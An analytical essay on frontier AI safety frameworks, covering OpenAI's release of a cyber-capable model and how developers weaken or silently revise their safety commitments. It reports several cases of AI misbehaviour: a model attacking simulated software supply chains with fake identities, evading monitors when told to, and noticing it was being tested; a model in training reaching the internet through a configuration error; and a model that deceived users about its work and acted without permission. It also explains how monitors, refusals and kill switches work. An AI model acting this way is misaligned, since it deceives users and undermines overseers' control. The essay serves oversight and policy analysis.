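OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection of the weights, and let the rest continue. It also began to monitor Astra for risky actions wherever the model worked as an agent, including in training. The framework required more safeguards for a model in Astra's position, but it left OpenAI to decide which work had to stop. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) is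 therefore partly right in describing the slowdown as required by the framework.

OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. A significant number of other jobs remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. The new monitoring increased the computing power needed for the activity it covered by roughly 20%. When the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

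In the same post, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework, because recent progress called for an approach that went beyond it.

### The finding and the release

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test based on known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. That score is weak evidence, because Astra may have learned about the flaws in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a case in which the model failed to exploit its assigned flaw, then recalled a different one and used that instead. But Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on flaws disclosed after its training data ended, and during that testing it discovered and used two previously unknown flaws.

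The stronger evidence came from long attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code, common tools and up to 64 helper agents, but the experts were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra broke out of a widely used browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked for an attack on the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

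Outside testing gave less clear results. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI declared the threshold met, though it could have argued for waiting because the definition refers to "many hardened" systems, and one browser and one operating system are not clearly many. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a later test that supports the decision. With its safeguards off, the model found its way through a test network that had passed a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in.

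OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it first raised the alarm. OpenAI identified two risks that its safeguards had to cover: attackers using the model, and the model acting without permission.

Against attackers, OpenAI relied partly on refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals would not be enough against a persistent attacker. If 20 such requests were independent, at least one would succeed with probability

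1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 0.83.

OpenAI therefore added other safeguards. Automated monitors check the model's internal activity and its answers, and the company can restrict or ban suspicious accounts. It also limited the most advanced hacking features to vetted security professionals. In tests that asked for a working demonstration of an attack, the ordinary version completed 2.4% of requests and the version for vetted users completed 92%. Four outside firms tried to get past the safeguards and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated searches found new methods, which the company then took steps to block.

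OpenAI relied on training and monitoring to guard against unauthorised actions by the model itself. In a test without production safeguards, modelled on the Hugging Face breach, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

On the day of release, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was also harder to monitor than its predecessor. In one test, a model must change how it writes its reasoning, for example by alternating capital and small letters. For reasoning of about a thousand tokens, Astra succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with that much control could leave out of its reasoning anything that would reveal misbehavior, and Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI wrote that it would not accept further decline in monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to demonstrate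 alignment, but it did not specify the limit.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra wrote about being tested in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo therefore treated the low rates of misbehaviour it saw as weak evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

Outsiders tested both the model and its safeguards, but OpenAI made the decision to release internally. The Safety Advisory Group drew on an internal report for its recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then judged the safeguards sufficient. The closest thing to a published Critical standard seems to be a passage in OpenAI's 1 September announcement. It requires safeguards that "robustly prevent" attackers from using the model for the most serious attacks and that quickly detect and contain misbehaviour by the model, but it gives no figure for how often they must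 succeed. OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards good enough in the same announcement.

### Faults that are not capabilities

Within weeks, Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that the model had created fake identities and slipped malicious code into simulated open-source projects. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that Astra first sent harmless contributions, then used other fake identities to praise its code until the reviewer accepted it. AISI had turned off some of the safeguards and given the model a summary of earlier failed attempts. Astra sometimes justified the attack by saying that it was harmless or that nobody had forbidden it.

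OpenAI and AISI tested Astra in different situations, so both results can be right. But a score of zero in one test did not mean that Astra would stay within its authority in the other. OpenAI had added a similar caution to its system card on 9 September.

On 20 September another model, still in training, used a configuration error to get past OpenAI's network restrictions and contact an outside chatbot, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, Business Today reports. This is better evidence that the monitoring works than the replay of the July breach, because nobody knew beforehand what the model would do. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, and resumed on 1 October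 without live internet access.

In late September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not part of that pause. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the reasons in a *Wall Street Journal* interview that thezvi quotes. The model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

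These are faults of conduct, which a list of dangerous capabilities does not include. GPT-6.1 Astra could have been as capable as the model OpenAI released a month earlier and still have been more dangerous to release. The framework covers conduct only indirectly. Once a model reaches High or Critical, OpenAI must also consider the risk that the model is misaligned. It can argue that the model follows instructions and does not deceive, though that argument would be weaker if the model lied to users. A deceptive model that reached neither level would not trigger the requirement.

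According to thezvi, Altman said on CNBC that the decision was part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. Safety and commercial interest therefore favored the same decision, so it is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if they conflicted. The company planned to train the same base model further. It published the system card for the next Astra model, GPT-6.2, on 17 November, about seven weeks later.

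### Reviews at every stage

By then OpenAI was basing its precautions on stages of development as well as capability levels, with a safety review between stages. In its statement of 18 November, OpenAI said it uses different protections at each stage. During research, it cannot yet count on a model to behave well, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. As a model gains access to more systems, OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls over what the model can do.

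These rules would have applied to the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, whatever capability level the model had reached.

OpenAI has also started to require safety cases for research. Its guidelines of 29 September call full safety cases an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines recommend that developers block training runs when models recognise too often that they are being tested, keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and hide a model's reasoning from the automated graders that reward it. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must approve a run. Thezvi considers this far better than current practice, but would also give the board and technical staff a veto. He would count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it, because the attempt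 shows that something is wrong with the model.

In November OpenAI connected this requirement to a system called Control Room. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. The system checks that the job is still authorised each time it needs output from a model. If staff or monitoring systems withdraw authorisation, the output stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, no job gets any output. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published independent tests of Control Room or figures on how often it has used the system.

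Control Room should make it harder for staff to skip the paperwork, but it provides no way to judge whether a safety case is sound. OpenAI still approves its own cases, and in its November statement it says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions about moving a model to the next stage.

### Did the limit hold?

OpenAI had apparently not published its new framework by early December 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still assesses models against the High and Critical levels. The company therefore released its first Critical model under the old framework, which it had expected to update before any model reached that level.

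There is a good argument that the limit worked. OpenAI told the public about its suspicion within a day, delayed a valuable product, accepted higher computing costs and withheld features that customers wanted. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability. Without a named level, OpenAI would have had less reason to run the tests, and outsiders would have had no standard for judging the result.

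A sceptic can reply that the limit stopped constraining OpenAI as soon as a model reached it. OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its rules 11 days after warning about the model, and it released the model 16 days after the announcement. The Next Web also points out that in July the company had dissolved the preparedness team, which was responsible for the framework.

The two sides disagree partly about which pauses the limit caused. OpenAI's own explanations suggest that it caused fewer of them than the timing implies:

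| What OpenAI did | Main reason it gave |
|---|---|
| Stopped research jobs in which advanced models could run code or reach the internet | Hugging Face breach |
| Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | Hugging Face breach |
| Held back its largest reinforcement learning run until 28 August | Both the breach and Astra's possible Critical level |
| Paused Astra work that fell short of new security requirements | Astra's possible Critical level |
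| Restricted Astra's most advanced hacking features at release | Astra's Critical level |
| Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days | A model in training reached the internet |
| Cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and exceeding its authority |

The table's second row is a simplification. On 18 August, OpenAI mentioned both the breach and Astra when explaining why it had slowed down, and on 1 September it linked the two-week pause more specifically to the breach. Even so, the broadest pauses followed incidents, and the only cancelled release followed tests of conduct. The Critical level mostly changed the conditions for continuing work on Astra and who could use its most dangerous features.

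OpenAI released Astra without publishing any new rules, so the sceptic's point about rewriting the rules is weaker than it looks. OpenAI didn't need new rules because the existing ones already allowed it to specify the missing safeguards and judge them itself. The limit made OpenAI add protections that it could build in a few weeks. Astra's release doesn't show whether OpenAI would pass the harder test of holding a model back for a year because adequate protections did not exist.

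## Telling an adapted commitment from a weakened one

OpenAI could release Astra without changing its framework, but developers often revise theirs and usually present the new version as an improvement, which it sometimes is. A limit on training compute written in 2023 covers fewer dangerous models each year, so a developer that never revises its framework also weakens its commitment.

A developer adapts a commitment when it changes the wording to keep covering the same harm. It weakens the commitment when the new wording covers less of that harm, or requires less of the developer once a model reaches the threshold.

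### A test for revisions

To tell the two apart, a reader can ask whether the old text would have forbidden something that the new one allows and, if so, whether the danger itself has changed. Let O be the situations in which the old text required the developer to stop or add protections, N the situations in which the new text requires at least as much, and D the situations that are really dangerous. The developer has weakened the commitment if

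O ∩ D ⊄ N,

meaning that the new text lets through at least one dangerous situation that the old text caught.

Suppose a developer replaces a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP with a ban on releasing any model that can shut down a hospital's network. The new text allows a very large model that is harmless, but harmless models are not in D, so this is adaptation. Suppose the developer then deletes a rule about attacks on an old operating system because the last hospital has stopped using it. This is also adaptation, because the new text allows something the old one forbade but the danger has gone. Finally, suppose the developer changes "we will not release such a model" to "we will not release such a model unless a rival already has". This is a weakening, because such a model is as dangerous to patients as before.

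A test of whether a revised commitment has been adapted or weakened has to consider the total danger, including the danger rivals' models already pose. Otherwise each developer could justify a weaker commitment by pointing to the danger from the others' models.

The test doesn't show whether weakening a commitment was wrong. A company can have good reasons to promise less, such as cost, competition or a requirement it cannot meet. Those reasons concern the company's own circumstances, and a company that relies on them should say that it is promising less.

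Three well-known revisions show how the test works in practice.

| Revision | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Early signs of autonomous replication require level 3 protections | Success at two- to eight-hour software tasks prompts more testing |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release of a model that scores High in persuasion after safeguards | No threshold for persuasion; rules on use and on the model's behaviour |
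| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause until the required protections are in place | Delay in certain competitive situations only |

### Anthropic turns a threshold into a checkpoint

Autonomous replication is a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep running there without human help. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, early signs of this ability put a model at level 3, and the company had to apply level 3 protections or pause. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this threshold with a "checkpoint", the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. When a model reaches the checkpoint, Anthropic is to run further tests and speed up its work on safeguards. Anthropic wrote that it would "aim" to have level 3 security, or be close to it, by the time a model reached the checkpoint.

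Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) presented the whole revision as a "more flexible and nuanced approach" and said that the company's first year under the policy had shown a need for flexibility. The policy treats the checkpoint as an early sign of automated AI research and other dangers, including replication, so one set of tests can warn of several problems.

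A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a forum post of the announcement, objected that Anthropic had replaced the old criterion with "a substantially riskier one". The commenter argued that a model that can replicate is already worrying, but one that can do AI research could be catastrophic, and the new policy required stronger protections only for models that can do AI research. The commenter also claimed that the 2023 policy had specified its tests in advance, and withdrew the claim when another reader showed that it had not, but still held that a response now depended less on test results and more on Anthropic's internal judgement.

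Another post, *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, pointed out that the old policy was about containment, which includes stopping a model from escaping. The new one was only about security against theft and mentioned replication in parentheses.

There is a case for the change that Anthropic could have made. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* includes a discussion of the warning test that the company had been using. The test had five tasks, and a model triggered it by passing at least half of them, which means three. To pass a task, the model had to succeed at least once in ten attempts. If a model succeeds in 10% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it passes a given task with probability

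1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65,

and passes at least three of the five about 77% of the time. A model that fails nine times out of ten may be a long way from surviving on its own, so a trigger this sensitive could force an expensive response too early.

That would justify a better warning test, but Anthropic also removed the threshold the test was meant to warn about. The old text required level 3 protections for a model with early signs of replication, and the new text did not. Models that can copy themselves were no less dangerous in 2024 than in 2023, so Anthropic weakened the commitment. The practical effect was probably small, since Anthropic activated level 3 protections for relevant models in May 2025 anyway, mainly because of the risk from chemical and biological weapons.

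### OpenAI takes persuasion out of its framework

In 2023 persuasion was one of OpenAI's four risk categories, with the same consequences as the others.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that the company would handle persuasion outside the framework, through the Model Spec (a document that describes how OpenAI's models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse, such as covert influence operations. OpenAI has five criteria for tracking a risk, and the announcement does not specify which of them persuasion fails to meet.

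OpenAI's position is reasonable in one respect, because persuasion often does harm gradually, through many messages to many people, and investigators who watch for influence operations may catch more of it than a single test before release. Like OpenAI, Anthropic thought the subject was unready for firm thresholds. In a footnote to its October 2024 policy, it wrote that it did not yet understand highly persuasive models well enough to include them in its commitments.

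But none of the substitutes can stop a release. A ban on political campaigning restricts what customers do with a model, however persuasive the model is, while the old rule applied before release. OpenAI also created a list of "research categories" for risks that might qualify for tracking later. It moved nuclear and radiological risks from the tracked categories to this list but left persuasion out, so the framework does not commit the company even to developing better tests for persuasion.

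Others have since moved in the opposite direction. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats harmful manipulation as one of four risks that a developer must always consider. Google DeepMind's framework has a critical level for harmful manipulation, and Anthropic has added it to the separate framework it publishes for legal compliance. One of the index's reviewers criticised leading companies for an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and for not discussing how they chose which risks to cover. OpenAI did publish its criteria for choosing risks, but the criticism about narrowness applies to the company.

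By the test, this is a weakening. The new text would no longer block the release of an extremely persuasive model, and OpenAI did not argue that such a model had become less dangerous. Instead, OpenAI changed its view of which dangers belong in the framework. It did, however, state the change openly and clearly in its announcement.

### Anthropic stops promising to pause

Anthropic loosened its 2023 commitment to pause in two steps. The first was its 2024 policy, which allowed interim measures instead of a pause if a model needed level 3 protections that were not ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve measures that gave "the same level of assurance" but were quicker or simpler. One reader of the announcement noted that this seemed to allow such a model to be used more or less indefinitely, with no rule for what should happen if the full protections proved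 unworkable. The policy still included a narrower promise to pause training if security fell short.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that promise too, along with a commitment to delete a model's weights in some cases. The company explained its decision by reviewing what it had hoped the original policy would achieve. It had wanted the policy to put pressure on its own staff, encourage rivals to adopt similar policies, and build agreement about risk whenever a model reached a threshold. It had also hoped governments would help with protections that no single company could provide.

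Anthropic judged that the first two hopes had largely come true. The others had not, for three reasons:

- The thresholds were more ambiguous than expected. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still unclear. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.
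- Governments had moved slowly, and politics had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the higher requirements. Anthropic cited RAND's assessment that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

The company considered defining the higher safety levels so that it could easily comply, but rejected the idea because it would undermine the spirit of the policy.

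This last point is a good argument for how Anthropic made the change. A company that keeps a promise in name but lowers the standard behind it misleads everyone who relies on the promise, so removing the promise openly is better. It is a weaker argument for making the change at all, because ambiguous evidence is a reason for caution, as Anthropic had argued when it applied level 3 protections without being sure that its models needed them. The other two reasons concern the burden of keeping the promise. If nobody can yet protect a model from the most capable states, building one that those states would want to steal is more dangerous.

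A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board", because the company had replaced a commitment to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. Anthropic believes its original policy encouraged rivals to adopt similar ones. If so, its retreat may encourage them to weaken theirs.

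The February revision is the clearest weakening of the three. The old text would have stopped Anthropic from training a dangerous model without adequate protection. The new text might not, and Anthropic did not claim that such models had become safer. Whether Anthropic was right to weaken the commitment depends mostly on the argument about rivals, but the commitment is weaker even if Anthropic sincerely believes that argument.

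### How much of a revision a reader can see

Critics noticed these three changes partly because the companies announced them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often developers announce their changes. Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every available version of twelve developers' frameworks, along with the changelogs, marked-up copies and blog posts explaining each revision. Only seven developers had published more than one labelled version. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions, recording whether each had stayed the same, become stronger or weaker, moved to another document or disappeared.

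A change counts as material if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firmly they must act, what they must disclose or what follows from a result. Changing "will" to "may" is material, while renumbering a section is not. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who had read only the developer's account would know about it.

A small example shows how the measure works. Imagine a developer that makes three material changes:

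| Old text | New text | Developer's announcement | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We will test every three months" | "We will test every six months" | "We have updated our testing schedule" | Partly announced |
| "An outside firm will repeat our tests" | "An outside firm may repeat our tests" | No mention | Silent |
| "We will report results to the board" | "We will publish results" | "We now publish our results" | Announced |

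If A is the number of announced changes, P the number partly announced and S the number of silent ones, then

strict rate = (P + S) / (A + P + S) = 2/3, or 67%,

lenient rate = S / (A + P + S) = 1/3, or 33%.

The statement "we have updated our testing schedule" counts as silence in the strict rate, because a reader cannot tell whether the developer now tests more or less often. In the lenient rate, the developer gets credit for mentioning the schedule.

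The real figures are close to these. Eight of the twelve revisions came with some explanation, and they contained 392 material changes. Of these changes, 64% were silent on the strict measure (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%) and 30% on the lenient one (26% to 35%). xAI made the other four revisions and published no explanation for any of them.

| Revision | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
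|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 to 2.0 | 56% | 15% | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 67% | 31% | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 57% | 24% | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 75% | 41% | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 48% | 11% | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 67% | 42% | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | 86% | 62% | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 71% | 25% | 11 | 4 | 9 |

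The table's first three rows are the revisions discussed above, so even the companies that openly announced a major change left many smaller ones unexplained. Longer accounts did not always explain a larger share of the changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words but left two-thirds of the changes unexplained on the strict measure. Google DeepMind explained version 3.1 in 358 words and had the lowest rate of unexplained changes.

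Marked-up copies that show every edit work better than prose descriptions of the changes. Anthropic has published marked-up copies for five revisions of its framework, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision. Zhu found that the copy for version 3.1 showed all five material changes, while the prose published with it left two of them unclear. Neither European nor Californian law requires developers to identify each change, so Zhu proposes a duty to list them.

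### What the silent changes were

In one of its silent changes, version 3.0 dropped Anthropic's promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards in future and to keep studying their risks. In the October 2024 policy, the list had one entry, the ability to significantly enhance or automate destructive cyberattacks. Zhu found no mention of the promise's removal in Anthropic's account of the changes.

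In early April 2026, Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a small group of trusted organisations because of its hacking ability, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The danger had grown, but less than two months earlier Anthropic had dropped its policy commitment to consider a threshold for it. Anthropic's compliance framework does cover cyberattacks, and its handling of Mythos suggests that the company was still paying attention to them. But a reader who wanted to know what Anthropic had promised about hacking would have had to compare the two versions of the policy line by line.

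OpenAI also made changes in its 2025 revision without flagging them. In its 2023 framework, it promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models. The revision made this optional, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentions the change. A new footnote states that fine-tuned or compressed versions of a model will ordinarily need no additional safeguards if the original was below High. This assumption is risky because fine-tuning can add a lot of capability.

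Meta was more open about its largest concession, disclosing in its changelog that the response to a "high risk" model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". In March 2025, however, Meta had replaced the file of an earlier version without changing the version number. The new file narrowed the framework's scope from models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones to only those that exceed them.

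### Which changes stay silent

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions, 75% weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Developers were also less open about these changes. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The difference appeared in seven of the eight explained revisions, the exception being Anthropic's change from version 1.0 to 2.0.

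The difference almost disappears on the lenient measure, at 33% and 30%. Developers therefore seem about equally likely to mention the subject of a change whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment, but less likely to make the direction clear when the commitment has become weaker. For example, Google DeepMind wrote that it had "sharpened" its capability levels in the revision that removed the "2x" from its threshold for AI research.

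The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments. With those included, weakenings make up about 48% of all material changes. A simple count gives a minor new reporting duty the same weight as a promise to pause, so neither percentage shows whether the frameworks became weaker overall. Zhu also codes a change as a weakening if it partly strengthens and partly weakens a commitment. Without these mixed cases, the 75% falls to 70%.

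Zhu's coding covers only one part of the test for weakening, which is whether the old text required something that the new text does not. It does not cover whether the danger changed. For example, Anthropic's removal of its rule to test after a fourfold rise in effective compute counts as a weakening, although that trigger had become a poor guide to risk and regular Risk Reports partly replaced it. Some of the 230 weakenings are probably sensible corrections, but readers cannot judge which ones unless they know about them. This is the stronger reason to worry when developers do not announce changes.

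### How far to trust the figures

A Claude model, made by Anthropic, did the first round of coding. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 commitments individually, and Claude models carried out the later checks. No other person coded the changes independently. Anthropic is one of the companies in the study, so using its models could bias the coding, though the results don't reflect well on Anthropic.

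The strict rate changed little during the final rounds of checking, from 67% to 64%. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% because the checks moved many changes from "silent" to "partly announced". Two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 commitments. Their agreement with the final codes on how openly the developer had announced a change was too low, by the usual standard, to support even tentative conclusions. The 30% should therefore carry less weight than the 64%.

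The rates also depend on the unit of counting. If a changelog mentions a group of safeguards and six commitments in that group change, they can count in the study as six partly announced changes. When Zhu counted by section instead, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Zhu made no comparison with other industries, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusual. Banks or drug companies might do no better when revising internal policies. Omitting a change from a changelog is also not evidence of concealment. People who write changelogs tend to describe the changes they set out to make and may overlook smaller ones. This would explain why so many changes go unmentioned, but not why weakenings go unmentioned more often. Zhu suggests that organisations naturally advertise what they add and say less about what they loosen, without necessarily meaning to deceive anyone.

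### The charge of moving the goalposts

The Future of Life Institute reached a similar conclusion about direction in its index, using a different method. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and the highest grade for safety frameworks, a B-.

The index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if they approached a danger threshold. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and recommended that Anthropic reverse the February change. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* described the retreat in similar terms. The index also noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly supported the option of a pause, but only if several companies in several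 countries stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify.

"Moving the goalposts" best describes changes to where a threshold lies, as when Google DeepMind removed a number from one. The changes to pause pledges mostly left the threshold in place and reduced what a company must do after crossing it. This can be worse, because a company can then appear candid by announcing that it has reached a threshold while carrying on much as before.

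The charge of weakening commitments is strongest against Anthropic and Meta, whose own documents describe the change. It is weaker against OpenAI, whose framework still requires a halt at the Critical threshold, although the reviewers pointed to a clause that lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model.

The reviewers' judgement also calls for some caution. Axios notes that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how far the reviewers disagreed. The reviewers' claim about pause pledges is easier to check than their grades, because anyone can compare the texts.

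Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights and let customers build in whatever safety controls they need. It added that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe. Its reply did not address the pause pledges. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP that the institute had contacted Mistral many times and that the company had not answered its survey.

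In response to the previous edition, in December 2025, OpenAI said that it continuously strengthens its protections, and Google DeepMind said that it would keep improving safety and governance "at pace with capabilities", according to The Star's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025). Both statements can be true of a company that has weakened a pledge to pause, because a company can improve its filters and monitoring while promising less about when it will stop.

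Anthropic had defended its new commitments in February, before the index appeared, calling them "more realistic" and arguing that they were still difficult to meet. That is a reason for promising less, and Anthropic did not claim that the danger had shrunk.

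## Rules for revising a list of forbidden capabilities

Readers often cannot tell from a developer's own account whether a revision has weakened a commitment, as Zhu found by comparing versions of frameworks. A revision rule can limit this problem. It has five parts:

- what triggers a review, such as a date or an incident;
- who may propose a change and who must approve it;
- when outsiders learn of the change;
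- what the developer must explain; and
- whether loosening a commitment is harder than tightening it.

A developer has to be able to tighten its list of forbidden capabilities quickly when a new technique gets around it, but should be slow to loosen the list when doing so would mainly relieve the company of a burden. Its revision rule therefore has to treat tightening and loosening differently.

### The developers' own rules

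Anthropic's current policy and the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 both describe how the company may change the text.

| Part | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | No date or event; the company updates the policy "as we learn more" | An assessment at least every 12 months, and after changes such as new capabilities, incidents or laws |
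| Who decides | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Seven named groups and officers may propose; the legal team runs the process; two boards oversee material updates |
| Notice | On or before the day the change takes effect | Within 30 days after a material update |
| Explanation | "Differences from the prior draft", in a changelog | Changes and justifications for material updates, in a changelog |
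| Harder to loosen? | No | No |

Anthropic gives earlier notice but sets no date for a review. In version 2.1 of its policy, the company promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded to a new set of required safeguards. That promise now appears only in the changelog entry for March 2025, not in the operative text of version 3.4. Anthropic's Risk Reports partly replace it. In them, the company must explain how it chose which risks to assess but need not reconsider where each threshold lies.

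Under the old trigger, Anthropic upgraded its safeguards when it thought a model might have reached a listed threshold, so a danger missing from the list could grow without prompting a review of the list.

The trust can advise on policy changes but cannot block them, even when they weaken the policy, although it can influence the board through the directors it appoints. Since April 2026 it has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and reject Anthropic's choice of reviewer.

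Material updates to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland "for oversight", but it is unclear whether either body must approve them. This procedure applies only to that framework. OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level is in its Preparedness Framework, which the company can rewrite without following the procedure.

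In version 3.0 of its safety framework, from September 2025, Google DeepMind promised to update the framework at least once a year, and sooner if the company had reasonable grounds to believe that the framework was no longer adequate or that the company was not following it. According to Zhu, the company has explained its revisions in different formats, using prose for version 3.0 and an itemised list for version 3.1.

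Anthropic's revision rule treats loosening a requirement like any other change. This matters because a company about to face a requirement has an obvious interest in narrowing it. In May 2025, for example, version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal a model's weights, from the attackers that level 3 security had to stop. The change took effect on 14 May, eight days before Anthropic activated that level of security for a new model. Anthropic announced the change clearly and gave reasons that may be sound, including that only a few employees would be capable of such a theft.

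Anthropic has a mild rule of this kind for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the public list of its safety goals. It will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve that goal. It also keeps old Roadmaps online and reports changes to them, so readers can check what changed. Anthropic states no equivalent rule for the thresholds.

### What California and the EU require

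California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. A developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. The act does not define "material", as Zhu points out, so the developer initially decides which changes count.

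In Europe the duties come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess their frameworks at least every 12 months. They must do so sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that a framework has become inadequate or that they are not following it, for example after a serious incident or near miss. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that describes how and why the framework changed. The signatory must also give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the update.

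The public may see less than the AI Office does. For example, OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as a public summary of the document it maintains under the Code.

Neither set of rules requires advance notice. Suppose a developer adopts a looser threshold on Monday 1 March 2027 and releases a model under it that Wednesday. The developer has until the following Monday to send the new text to the AI Office and until 31 March to publish it under California's rules, by which time customers will have been using the model for four weeks. Anthropic's own rule is better because it requires the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but outsiders still have no time to object beforehand.

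### Why a justification can hide the change

A developer can explain why it changed its framework without saying what changed. Anthropic's changelog has an example of an entry that gives the reason for a change and an example of one that describes the change itself.

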